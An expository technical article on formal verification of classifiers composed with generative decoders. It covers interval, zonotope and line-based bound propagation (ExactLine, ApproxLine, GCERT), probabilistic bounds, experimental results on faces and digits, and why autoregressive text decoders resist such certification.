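# Certifying classifiers over the outputs of a generative model, and why text decoders resist it

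## Stating what is to be certified

Neural network verification is the study of mathematical proofs about how a trained network behaves. Most of these proofs concern classifiers, which are networks that assign a label to an input such as a photograph or a sentence. Each proof, called a certificate, covers a whole set of inputs, for example by showing that every image in the set gets the label "dog". Testing cannot replace a certificate because the set is usually infinite, or finite but far too large to test one by one.

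One way to define the set of inputs that a certificate must cover is to use a second network, a generative model that produces images or text. Its decoder, written g, maps a latent code z, a vector that may have only a few dozen entries, to an output. A region of latent codes therefore defines a set of outputs, and a proof that covers the region covers every image or sentence the decoder can make from it. Researchers have had such proofs for image decoders since around 2020, but proofs for text decoders, which emit words one at a time, have been harder to obtain.

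### Sets without a formula

Albarghouthi's (2021) *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* divides a specification into a precondition, which defines the inputs, and a postcondition, which defines what the network must do on them. In one example, c is a greyscale image of a handwritten digit, with 784 pixels valued between 0 and 1. The precondition covers every image x that differs from c by at most 0.1 at each pixel, and the postcondition requires x to get the same label as c. This requirement is deliberately modest. Nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture a picture of a cat, so full correctness can't be verified, and verifiers instead check narrower properties that can be written as formulas.

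Some properties of text can be written as a formula. For example, one can use a thesaurus to list every sentence that replaces words of a given sentence with synonyms. The list is finite, though it grows exponentially with the length of the sentence. "Every paraphrase of this sentence gets the same label" is clear enough to a person but has no formula. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from proposed laws that would require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. Users ask in endless ways, from "Are you a Robot?" to "Am i texting to a real human?".

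Images raise the same difficulty when the property concerns their content. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) present their own verifier in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*. They say it is an open question how to define the set of images that contain a pedestrian, and they mention simulators and image generation as possible answers.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, worked that idea out. They collect pairs of examples in which the second is a real variant of the first, for instance the same scene under different lighting, and train a generator g(z, x) that turns x into such variants as z changes. The set of variants of x is then

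S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

The set of images S(x) has no formula, but the ball of latent codes ‖z‖ ≤ ε does, so a verifier can start from the ball. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) starts instead from the line segment between two latent codes, one encoding a photograph of a face and the other its mirror image. Decoding the points along the segment gives the head at intermediate angles. The property to be certified is that a detector for an attribute such as "bald" gives the same output for every image decoded from the segment.

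The text version would work the same way. One would encode a review such as "The film was a delight", take the latent codes near the review's own code, and use the sentences decoded from them as a proxy for the review's paraphrases.

### The property

Write Z for the latent region, f for the classifier and c for the label it ought to give. The property is

for all z in Z, f(g(z)) = c.

The decoder followed by the classifier is a single network, a function of z. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses this composition, joining an image generator to a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. In the version that later became a public benchmark, the joined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent variables. A verifier can handle a four-dimensional box of these inputs, though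 it could not handle every possible camera image.

Z may be a segment, a box or a ball. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses convex polytopes, flat-sided regions of latent space that correspond to particular control actions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from the field's annual competition in which Z is a ball. A generator shears a handwritten digit by an amount that depends on z, and the task is to show that the classifier still classifies the digit correctly for every z in the ball.

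A weaker property asks only for most of the region. It needs a probability distribution μ over Z, such as the uniform distribution on a segment, and reads

Pr over z drawn from μ of [ f(g(z)) = c ] ≥ 0.95.

Mirman and colleagues use this form to measure how badly a property fails when it does not hold everywhere. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, use it because many generative models have normally distributed latent variables, which can take extreme values that may yield garbage. A property required to hold for all codes would then fail for reasons of no interest. They therefore require it to hold with high probability over the latent variables, for every conditioning input in a given set.

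The 95% is a share of latent codes, weighted by μ. It is not a share of the sentences people write, or even of the distinct sentences the decoder produces, since many neighboring codes may decode to the same sentence.

A clean test run does not establish either property. Suppose the classifier fails on a thousandth of the region. A test that draws 1,000 codes at random will miss the failure with probability 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. Sampling can give a proper bound on the failure rate, but the bound comes with a confidence level. In a comparison by Mirman and colleagues, their own analysis gave bounds on the probability that always hold, while sampling gave bounds that hold with 99.99% confidence. Randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of an input, also gives a statistical certificate.

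### What a verifier can answer

Given a network and a specification, a verifier may return a proof that the specification holds, a counterexample, or "unknown" if its method was too coarse or it ran out of time. Here, a counterexample is a code z in Z for which f(g(z)) is not c.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Completeness can require a great deal of computation. For the many networks that use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, computing the exact set of reachable outputs is NP-complete, as Lemesle and colleagues note, and in practice the running time can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. Many tools therefore run faster by sometimes returning "unknown", which is not evidence that the property is false.

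Unsoundness is a much worse fault, and the competition's scoring reflects that. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, is unsound by design. It searches for the network's extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and declares the property proved if the range it has found contains no violation. That range can be smaller than the true range but never larger, so the tool can miss violations. Its developer calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

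A verifier's output can mean the opposite of what its wording suggests. Competition files describe the violation, so "unsat" means that the property holds and "sat" that a counterexample exists. Casadio and colleagues likewise use "true" when an offending input exists. The proofs also usually concern a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas deployed networks round. PyRAT can allow for rounding by taking the most pessimistic result at each operation, though only in a slower mode on ordinary processors. This does not solve the problem entirely. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the floating-point operations around them and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. Because they were built adversarially, the result does not estimate how often an ordinary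 network violates its certificate, but it does show that a certificate for the mathematical network does not automatically apply to the running program.

### Pushing bounds through a network

Most fast verifiers work by bound propagation. They start with a set that contains the whole region Z and compute, layer by layer, a set that contains every value the network can take there. The exact sets quickly become unmanageable, so the verifier replaces them with larger, simpler ones, a step called relaxation. If no step leaves out a reachable value, the final set contains all the real outputs, and if every output in that set gives label c, the property holds.

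The simplest relaxation keeps one interval for each neuron. Take a toy decoder that turns a single number z into an image of two pixels,

a = ReLU(z + 2) and b = ReLU(z + 1),

and a classifier that gives label c when a is brighter than b, that is, when a − b > 0. Let Z be the interval from −1 to 1.

For the first pixel, z + 2 lies in [1, 3], and ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so a lies in [1, 3]. In the same way, b lies in [0, 2]. The lower bound on a − b is the smallest a minus the largest b, 1 − 2 = −1, and the upper bound is 3 − 0 = 3. The interval [−1, 3] contains negative numbers, so the verifier returns "unknown".

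Yet the property is true. Neither pixel is ever negative before the ReLU, so a − b = (z + 2) − (z + 1) = 1 for every z in the region. The intervals don't capture that a and b rise and fall together. The value −1 comes from pairing the darkest a with the brightest b, which no single z produces.

One remedy is to split the region, a method called branch and bound. On the quarter of Z from −1 to −0.5, a lies in [1, 1.5] and b in [0, 0.5], so a − b is at least 0.5. The same bound holds on the other three quarters, which proves that a − b is at least 0.5 on all of Z. Branch and bound works well when the latent region has few dimensions, but the number of boxes grows quickly. Cutting each dimension into four pieces makes 4 boxes in one dimension and over a million in ten.

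Richer shapes avoid some of the splitting. A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols that range over [−1, 1]. With z = ε, the pixels become a = 2 + ε and b = 1 + ε, and the ε cancels in their difference, leaving exactly 1. Zonotopes lose precision only where a ReLU's input may have either sign. For an input in [−1, 1], the rule that Albarghouthi derives encloses the output in 0.25 + 0.5ε + 0.25ε′, where ε′ is a new symbol. This ranges from −0.5 to 1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. General polyhedra fit more tightly, but each bound requires solving a linear program. DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related methods, compromise by keeping one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound per neuron, expressed in terms of earlier neurons. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 competition, tunes the slopes of these lines by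 gradient ascent and combines them with branch and bound.

### Image decoders and text decoders

An image decoder suits this procedure because it is a fixed stack of layers, each a continuous function of the previous layer's output, and it computes all the pixels in one pass. Adding a classifier after the decoder gives a longer stack of the same kind.

A text decoder works in a loop. It has a vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has an embedding, a vector that represents it inside the model. At step t the network takes the latent code and the embeddings of the prefix, the tokens produced so far, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

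p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_k exp(ℓ_k).

With three tokens and logits 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0, the probabilities are about 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03. The decoder must then choose one token. Greedy decoding takes the argmax, the token with the highest logit, which is the first one here. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it would take the second token nearly half the time. The program then looks up the chosen token's embedding, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again. This loop, called autoregressive decoding, repeats until the decoder chooses a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

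| | Image decoder | Text decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Input to one pass | the latent code | the latent code and the prefix |
| Result of one pass | every pixel | one logit per token in the vocabulary |
| Final operation | a continuous function | a choice of one token |
| Number of passes | one | one per token, until the end token |
| Effect of a slight change in z | slightly different pixels | no change, or a different token and perhaps a different continuation |

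If the decoder draws tokens at random, g(z) is no longer a single sentence, so "f(g(z)) = c" has no definite meaning. To define the property, one must prescribe greedy decoding, treat the random draws as extra inputs alongside z, or require the label c for every token sequence the sampler could produce. The last option is far stronger than the first, because a sampler that gives every token positive probability can in principle produce any text.

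The loop is also awkward because its length can vary. Albarghouthi points out that a recurrent network reading a sentence of n words loops n times, so a verifier can unroll it into an ordinary stack of layers before it starts. A network that writes a sentence stops when it produces the end token, which may happen at different steps for different codes in Z. Benchmark designers already avoid simpler kinds of branching. Ladner and colleagues report that the proposers of a database benchmark in the competition had a system in which the first network's prediction selects one of several second networks. The proposers found this switch inconvenient or unsupported for verification and trained a single larger network instead.

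### What the generator leaves out

Every certificate of this form, for images or for text, covers only the outputs that g produces from Z. If the decoder never generates a certain paraphrase, the certificate does not cover it, however natural the sentence may be.

Wong and Kolter acknowledge that a learned set lacks the rigour of a mathematical one, and propose a check. They take a real variant x̃ of x that was held out of the generator's training data, and search the ball for the code whose output is closest to x̃. If the remaining distance is small for most such variants, the set at least contains points close to most of them. Researchers have measured this kind of coverage for several image generators. But the proof holds only for the outputs g(z, x), so it does not cover an x̃ that is merely close to one. One may hope that a few slightly different pixels do not matter in an image, but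 that hope is weaker for sentences, since two that differ by a single "not" can deserve opposite labels.

The generator can also make the opposite error and produce things that do not belong in the set, such as a blurred non-face or a sentence that no longer means what the original did. The verifier may then find a counterexample that reflects a flaw in the generator rather than the classifier. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats this as manageable, because a person can inspect the counterexample, decide which network failed, and train the generator further where it is weak. This helps only when verification fails. A successful proof leaves no counterexample to inspect, and a proof is easier to obtain when the generator misses half the real paraphrases.

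Mirman and colleagues point out that someone who trusts either the generator or the classifier can use the same proof to judge the other. Someone who trusts neither still learns that the two agree on Z. The certificate must specify the decoder's exact weights, the latent region and, for text, the decoding rule, because changing any of them changes the set of outputs and requires a new proof.

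## Bounding a line of latent codes through an image decoder

The head-turning property that Mirman and colleagues wanted to prove concerns a line segment of latent codes, which is about the simplest latent region possible. If e₁ and e₂ are the codes of the face and its mirror image, every code between them has the form e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), with α between 0 and 1. In 2020 they called their verifier for such segments ApproxLine. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presented a later version, GenProve.

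### Why a single convex set fails

A decoder with ReLU layers turns the segment of latent codes into a chain of straight pieces in the space of all images, which has one dimension for each pixel value. Interval, zonotope and polyhedron methods enclose this chain in one convex set, meaning a set that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The chain runs from the decoded face to the decoded mirror image, so the set must also contain the midpoint between them. This midpoint is their pixel-by-pixel average, an image of a left-facing head laid over a right-facing one.

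A good decoder turns the halfway code into a head seen from the front, and no code on the segment produces the double exposure. But the verifier's set contains the double exposure, so the proof succeeds only if the classifier labels that picture correctly too. The classifier wasn't trained on such pictures and may well get them wrong, in which case the verifier returns "unknown" for a true property.

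A tighter convex shape would not help, because even the tightest one around the chain, its convex hull, contains the average. Mirman and colleagues make the same point against *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier method of certifying probabilities. PROVEN uses the linear bounds computed by verifiers such as CROWN to bound the probability of misclassification. This works well for random noise around a single input, where PROVEN could certify larger perturbations than worst-case analysis by giving up 0.01% of confidence. But Mirman and colleagues argue that on a segment between two faces, its lower bound on the probability of a correct answer would be 0, because the linear bounds would also have to hold for the nonsensical pictures. Their argument is theoretical, and their experiments do not include PROVEN.

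The objection applies to a single convex set around the whole chain. The verifier can instead cut the latent segment into short pieces and enclose the images from each piece separately. The two ends of a piece then decode to nearly the same face, so their average is still a face. The verifier must still decide where to cut.

### Following the line exactly

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) showed how to find the cuts exactly for ReLU networks. Their method, ExactLine, relies on a ReLU being linear on either side of zero. If no ReLU's input changes sign along a segment, the layer is affine (linear plus a constant) on that segment. The layer then maps the segment to another straight segment, so the outputs at the two endpoints determine every output between them.

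Their toy example is a network that takes a person's age and income and returns a loan-approval score and a premium. The person is 20 and earns $30,000 a year, and expects to earn $50,000 at 30. With income in thousands, the score before the ReLU is

−1.7 × age + income + 3,

which rises from −1 to 2 over the ten years and changes sign a third of the way along, at age 23⅓. The premium before the ReLU is

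2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3,

which falls from 4 to −2 and changes sign two thirds of the way along, at age 26⅔. In general, an input that goes from a to b, with opposite signs, reaches zero at the fraction a/(a − b) of the way. The two cuts make three pieces, and four points now describe the network's output at every moment of the ten years.

In a deeper network, ExactLine treats each piece as a new segment and cuts it again wherever the input to a ReLU in the next layer changes sign. It needs no branching to handle the two-pixel decoder from the previous section, on which intervals returned "unknown". No ReLU input changes sign between latent codes −1 and 1, so the decoder maps that segment to the straight line from (1, 0) to (3, 2). Since a − b equals 1 at both ends of the line, it equals 1 everywhere in between.

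The method is practical because a straight line passes through few combinations of ReLU signs. A layer with ten ReLUs has 1,024 possible combinations, but each ReLU's input changes sign at most once along the line, so the line passes through at most eleven of them. The pieces still multiply with depth, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's worst-case count for l ReLU layers of d units each grows as d to the power l. In practice most ReLUs keep the same sign along the whole segment, and ExactLine often finished within seconds on networks of more than 60,000 units.

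ExactLine can also find changes in a network's output that sampling misses. One example is a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. As the distance to an oncoming plane varied, ExactLine revealed a stretch where the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong left" and back. A sampled plot of the same distances missed this stretch because its points were too far apart.

Exact splitting is harder for decoders than for classifiers, because a decoder has to turn a short code into a detailed picture. Mirman and colleagues found that better decoders produce more pieces, and they suggest thinking of the number of pieces as the model's "generative resolution". On their face decoder, exact splitting often ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte graphics card.

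### Replacing short pieces with boxes

ApproxLine saves memory by approximating some of the pieces. It keeps a list of segments and boxes, where a box is a set of intervals, one for each neuron. The list starts with a single segment, from e₁ to e₂, and ApproxLine passes the list through the decoder and then the classifier as follows.

1. Apply the layer's weights to the endpoints of every segment.
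2. Cut each segment wherever a ReLU's input changes sign, and apply the ReLU to the endpoints of the resulting pieces.
3. Push any existing boxes through the same layer with interval arithmetic.
4. Before each convolutional layer, replace runs of short neighbouring segments with boxes, and merge the boxes in each run into one.
5. After the classifier's last layer, check every remaining segment and box against the property.

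The final check takes little compute. If the classifier detects "bald" when a certain output is positive, a segment passes when that output is positive at both ends, and a box passes when its lower bound for that output is positive. If every segment and box on the list passes, the property holds for the whole latent segment. A segment that fails contains a real counterexample, because each of its points is the network's true output for some code between e₁ and e₂. A box, however, may fail only because it is too big and includes values the network never produces for those codes.

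The choice of pieces in step 4 matters a lot because the smallest box around a segment has the segment as its diagonal and is otherwise filled with activations that the network never produces. Boxing a short segment adds little error, but boxing a long one brings back the problem with intervals. ApproxLine therefore boxes no segments in chains of up to 1,000 points. On a longer chain, it boxes segments in order until it meets one whose length is above a set percentile or until it has passed a set fraction of the chain's points. It then merges those boxes, leaves the next segment exact and starts again. In the main experiment on faces, only the shortest 2% of segments qualified for boxing, and no run of boxed segments could cover much more than a hundredth of the chain's points.

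If the graphics card runs out of memory anyway, ApproxLine restarts with looser settings. Many verifiers instead start with a coarse answer and refine it. Mirman and colleagues found that starting with the more precise settings was faster overall, because ApproxLine ran out of memory only occasionally and rarely ran out of time.

ExactLine and plain interval arithmetic are the two extremes of this procedure. Without step 4, ApproxLine computes the exact set of outputs, as ExactLine does. If it boxes the original segment before the first layer, the rest is interval arithmetic, which is fast but usually proves nothing. Any setting in between is sound, because each box contains the segments it replaces.

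### From pieces to probabilities

The same list can bound the share of the latent segment on which a property holds. Each segment or box needs a weight equal to the fraction of codes between e₁ and e₂ that end up in it. The original segment has weight 1. A cut divides a segment's weight in proportion to the lengths of the two parts, and a merged box gets the sum of the weights of the pieces merged into it.

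Mirman and colleagues give an example with two-pixel images, in which the decoder has turned the latent segment into a chain of four pieces through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). The pieces have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The second piece is much shorter than the first but has the same weight, because a piece's weight is the fraction of latent codes that decode to it, not its length.

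The classifier's first step is a ReLU. On the first and third pieces, the first pixel changes sign exactly halfway, so ApproxLine cuts both in half, which makes six pieces in total. The ReLU then sets the negative values to zero.

| Piece after the ReLU | Weight | What ApproxLine does with it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) to (0, 2.5) | 0.1 | puts it in the box |
| (0, 2.5) to (0, 3) | 0.1 | puts it in the box |
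| (0, 3) to (0, 3.5) | 0.2 | puts it in the box |
| (0, 3.5) to (0, 4) | 0.1 | puts it in the box |
| (0, 4) to (1, 4.5) | 0.1 | puts it in the box |
| (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | 0.4 | keeps it as a segment |

The first five pieces are short and close together. One box with opposite corners at (0, 2) and (1, 4.5) covers them all and has weight 0.6. Two corners and two endpoints now replace the chain's seven points.

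The last layer computes two scores, and the classifier picks class 1 when the first is higher. The first score is higher everywhere in the box, so the box adds its full 0.6 to the lower bound. The remaining segment includes a point with scores 2.75 and 3, where the classifier picks class 2, so that whole segment adds nothing. The classifier therefore picks class 1 for at least 60% of the latent segment.

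ApproxLine can tighten this bound with little extra computation. Codes are spread evenly along the surviving segment, so it can cut the segment where the scores tie and count the part on which class 1 wins. If the tie came three quarters of the way along, class 1 would gain another 0.3 and the probability would be exactly 0.9. ApproxLine can't divide a box this way because it no longer tracks where in the box the probability lies.

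Write e for the weight of all the parts of segments that satisfy the property. The bounds are then

lower bound = e + total weight of the boxes that lie entirely inside the property,

upper bound = e + total weight of the boxes that lie at least partly inside it.

The gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability is the total weight of the boxes that straddle the classifier's decision boundary, so even a very loose box doesn't widen the gap if it stays on one side. The earlier method of Dvijotham and colleagues gave only an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

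This approach is called probabilistic abstract interpretation, which *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) describes as a systematic way to lift an ordinary program analysis to the probabilistic setting. Not every such method yields a guarantee. One method proposed in that paper groups the inputs into clusters and sends only the centre of each cluster through the network. The centre does not enclose the other points, so the result is an estimate of where the outputs go. ApproxLine's bounds depend on the fact that its boxes enclose what they replace.

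In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) add up probabilities in a similar way, but over regions of the input space. They divide the space into boxes and use CROWN to try to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. A box is undecided if neither proof succeeds. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. They keep dividing the most probable undecided box until the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a threshold. The method handles normally distributed inputs in several dimensions, not just along a line, but they tested it on controllers for aircraft and a rocket lander, not image decoders.

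### Results on faces

Mirman and colleagues ran their main tests on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes such as "bald", "young" and "mustache". They scaled the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and trained several autoencoders, each a pair of networks in which one encodes a picture as a latent code of 32 or 64 entries and the other decodes it. The decoder had 74,128 neurons, and the classifier, which detects all 40 attributes, had 24,676.

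The first test used 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes. For each pair and attribute, each method had to bound the fraction of the line segment between the two photographs' latent codes on which the classifier's output stays the same. ApproxLine's upper and lower bounds on the average fraction differed by less than 0.002, and it took under 30 seconds on average. Exact splitting often ran out of memory. HZono, a variant of the zonotope method that needs less computation, was the fastest but did not prove anything.

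The comparison with sampling shows that ApproxLine was clearly better at producing very tight bounds, but it doesn't show that sampling is slow when a rough figure at 99.99% confidence is enough. Mirman and colleagues ran the sampler until its interval, at that confidence, was narrower than 0.002, a target they took from ApproxLine's best result. When the true share is near one half, an interval that narrow takes nearly four million samples, although about 5,000 are enough if every sample succeeds. They also recorded any run that exceeded 60 seconds as [0, 1], the interval that gives no information, even if the sampler had by then narrowed the answer to within one percent.

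Zonotope and DeepZono, two zonotope methods with greater precision, needed too much memory for the face networks. Mirman and colleagues therefore compared them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, again using 100 pairs. Neither zonotope method proved anything. Exact splitting succeeded in every case but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. The size of these networks is unclear because the main text gives the digit decoder 74,128 neurons and the appendix gives it 14,512. The zonotope results support the argument about convex sets, but only for a single set covering the whole segment, because the comparison did not include a zonotope verifier that first cuts the segment into pieces.

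For the head-turning property, Mirman and colleagues used one photograph, its mirror image and four autoencoders. ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stay correct at every point of the segment. For each of the others, the classifier's answer was wrong at some codes on the segment, so a more precise verifier could not have proved them either. The probability bounds were less than 0.000003 apart, and each computation took under 50 seconds. Because the bounds were so close, they could rank the four autoencoders by how well they preserve attributes as the head turns. The best had 64 latent dimensions and was trained partly by the adversarial method, in which a second network learns to tell generated pictures from real ones.

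A third test added a moustache to a single face by moving its latent code along a direction that corresponds to having one, computed from 80,000 training images. ApproxLine proved 30 of the 40 attributes stable over the whole segment, including "bald" and "young". "NoBeard" was not stable, and the share of the segment on which it kept its value lies between 0.83522 and 0.83528.

These bounds do not show whether the classifier or the decoder is at fault on the remaining 16% of the segment. The classifier may be misclassifying moustaches as beards, or the decoder may be generating a beard, since many of the men with moustaches in the training images presumably had beards too.

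### What the method needs

Mapping a segment by its endpoints works only if every layer is piecewise linear, as ReLU, max-pooling and convolution are. Sigmoid and tanh bend a straight segment into a curve, and many image generators end with one of them to keep pixel values in range. A verifier could enclose each curve in a box, but then every piece would enter the classifier as a box, and the boxes would have to be small for the proof to succeed. The face decoder in these experiments avoids the problem by ending in a convolution with no activation function after it.

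The layers must also be continuous, so that each piece of the chain begins where the previous one ended. A text decoder violates this condition when it jumps from one token to another.

The method also requires the region to be a line segment, which covers almost none of a 64-dimensional latent space. The head-turning certificate covers one face at the angles the decoder generates between two poses. It does not cover the same face in slightly different light, unless the light changes along that segment, and each new photograph needs its own computation.

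The choice of line also matters, because a straight path between two codes may change age or hair along with the pose. A certificate for that path then covers the combined changes rather than pose alone. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this with GCERT, a framework that represents each kind of change to an image as a direction in latent space. The paper identifies two properties, independence and continuity, that make the latent space precise enough to certify such changes.

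Moving from a line to a wider region removes the method's main advantage, which is that two endpoints describe a segment completely. A flat patch of codes needs a polygon, and each ReLU that changes sign can cut many polygons at once. Other researchers have therefore used different techniques for wider latent regions. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) adds an invertible encoder to the network under test. Giacomarra, Hosseini and Paoletti search the latent spaces of planning models for regions in which every generated plan is correct.

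## Bounding wider latent regions of image generators

A segment of latent codes covers change along only one line. To cover every mixture of slant, thickness and position that a generator can give a handwritten digit, the latent region must be a box or a ball. The most direct approach is to run a general verifier on the decoder and classifier together and accept that the regions will be small. Researchers have also retrained generators so that segments suffice, and have left the decoder out of the proof. These methods certify different sets of images, so a larger number from one method is not always a stronger guarantee.

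### Running a general verifier on the joined network

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) used generators of the kind that Wong and Kolter train, which turn an image and a latent code into a variant of that image. Their codes had eight entries. One generator, for example, sheared digits, and another added fog to small colour photographs. The latent region was a ball ‖z‖ ≤ δ, and they looked for the largest δ for which the classifier provably keeps the right label.

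The main obstacle was the generator's last layer, which applies a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−v)), to every pixel value, 784 for a digit and 3,072 for a colour photograph. A verifier can split a ReLU into two straight pieces and treat each exactly, but a sigmoid has no straight pieces. Existing verifiers bounded each sigmoid once and could not tighten those bounds if the proof failed.

Wu and colleagues tighten the bounds only where a failed proof shows the need, a technique called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

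1. Enclose each sigmoid between one upper and one lower line.
2. Ask Marabou, a verifier for piecewise linear networks, for a code in the ball at which this relaxed network gives a wrong label.
3. If there is no such code, the property holds.
4. If there is one, compare each pixel value in the counterexample with the sigmoid's true value. If they all match, the counterexample is real.
5. Otherwise, give some of the mismatched pixels a tighter bound, made of two line segments that meet on the curve, and return to step 2.

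Suppose a sigmoid's input ranges from 0 to 4, so that its output rises from 0.5 to 0.982. The lower line joins those two endpoints and has height 0.741 at input 2, where the sigmoid's value is 0.881. Marabou may therefore return a counterexample in which this pixel has input 2 and brightness 0.75, a combination the generator never produces. The new lower bound joins (0, 0.5), (2, 0.881) and (4, 0.982) with two line segments. It excludes the false brightness but no real one, because the curve never falls below either segment.

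Each two-piece bound adds a case for Marabou to check, so the procedure adds at most 30 in the first round and doubles the limit each round after that. On the smallest pair of digit networks, the average certified radius was 0.104 with lines alone and 0.139 when Marabou also treated the ReLUs exactly. Refinement raised it to 0.157 but increased the average time from 8 seconds to 84. When every sigmoid had a two-piece or three-piece bound from the start, the average radius was only 0.137. Across all the networks tested, the average radius with refinement was between 0.118 and 0.157 for sheared digits and between 0.172 and 0.287 for foggy photographs.

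These regions are small. The entries of z are measured in standard deviations of the generator's own distribution of variants, and a random eight-entry code from that distribution typically has length about 2.7. Even a box with every entry between −0.2 and 0.2 would contain fewer than one random code in a million. The box could cover a larger share of the distinct images, since some entries may hardly affect the picture. The same δ can also change one image faintly and another visibly, because the generator scales the code differently for each.

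The range a proof can cover depends heavily on the kind of change. In another test, Wu and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images for each kind and allowed 20 minutes per proof.

| Change | Certified at δ = 0.1 | At δ = 0.2 | At δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
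| Photographs, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

An image missing from these counts may have a real counterexample, or the verifier may have run out of time.

The certified share also depends on how the classifier was trained. At δ = 0.1, the verifier certified 62.4% of sheared digits for an ordinarily trained classifier and 86.6% for one trained with the learned variations. Two other classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on generated variants, 78.7% and 79.5%, but their certified shares were 37.0% and 73.8%. Part of that gap may arise because one network is harder to bound.

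The networks in these experiments were small. The digit generators had one hidden layer of 200 or 400 units, and the classifiers had two hidden layers of at most 128. Hanspal and Lomuscio compared decoders of different sizes. They joined a gender classifier for 64-by-64-pixel faces to each of three decoders and ran VeriNet, a general verifier based on linear programming, on 100 latent segments per decoder.

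| Decoder | Activations to verify | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | about 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| Deeper | about 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 |
| ResNet-18 type | about 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 |

VeriNet proved nothing about the largest decoder, which produced the most realistic faces by a standard measure. These queries covered only segments, which are easier than boxes or balls and for which specialised methods such as ApproxLine exist.

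### Retraining the generator so that a segment is enough

All rotations of a digit by up to 30 degrees differ only in angle. If a generator placed them along a straight line in latent space, a verifier would need to check only a segment of that line. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, by Yuan, Wang and Su, presents GCERT, a framework that aims to produce such lines for rotation, weather, hairstyle and many other changes.

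For each change, GCERT needs a direction that leaves everything else alone, a requirement called independence. At a given code z, the Jacobian matrix J records how fast each pixel changes as each entry of z changes. GCERT separates JᵀJ into a low-rank part and noise, then applies singular value decomposition to the low-rank part. This yields perpendicular directions that change the image and others that barely affect it. For a large set of celebrity faces, about 35 directions changed the image. To alter only the eyes, GCERT takes a direction that changes the eye pixels and projects it onto the directions that leave the rest of the face unchanged.

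The other requirement is continuity, which means that the image changes steadily along the direction. During training, GCERT repeatedly picks two codes and a third code between them. An extra penalty pulls the third code's image towards a mixture of the two end images, weighted by how close the third code is to each end code. On its own, this penalty would favour double exposures like the overlaid heads in Mirman and colleagues' argument, so GCERT keeps the original training objective, which rewards realistic images.

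GCERT also avoids the sigmoid problem. For exact results, it replaces the generator's final sigmoid with two nested ReLUs that keep pixel values between 0 and 1. This makes the generator piecewise linear, so ExactLine can follow a segment through it.

Yuan, Wang and Su tested four digit classifiers in this way. A network with three fully connected layers provably kept its answer through rotations averaging 41.1 degrees, and a deeper convolutional network trained on rotated, shifted and rescaled digits did so through rotations averaging 90 degrees. Each proof took between one and four seconds. For a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person, they bounded the share of each segment on which the answer stays the same. That share was at least 97.6% when the face turned, but between 60.3% and 69.7% when the eyes closed or glasses appeared. With a coarser verifier, they also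 tested driving scenes of 256 by 128 pixels and certified the steering decision for 97.5% of images in light rain and 61.7% in heavy fog.

The angles refer to the images the generator decodes, which may not match true rotation. To test continuity, Yuan, Wang and Su sampled codes between pairs of images and checked that the decoded digits never changed by more than the two end images did. All 10,000 checks passed, but sampling proves nothing about the codes that were not sampled. The test also cannot show that every true rotation appears somewhere on the segment.

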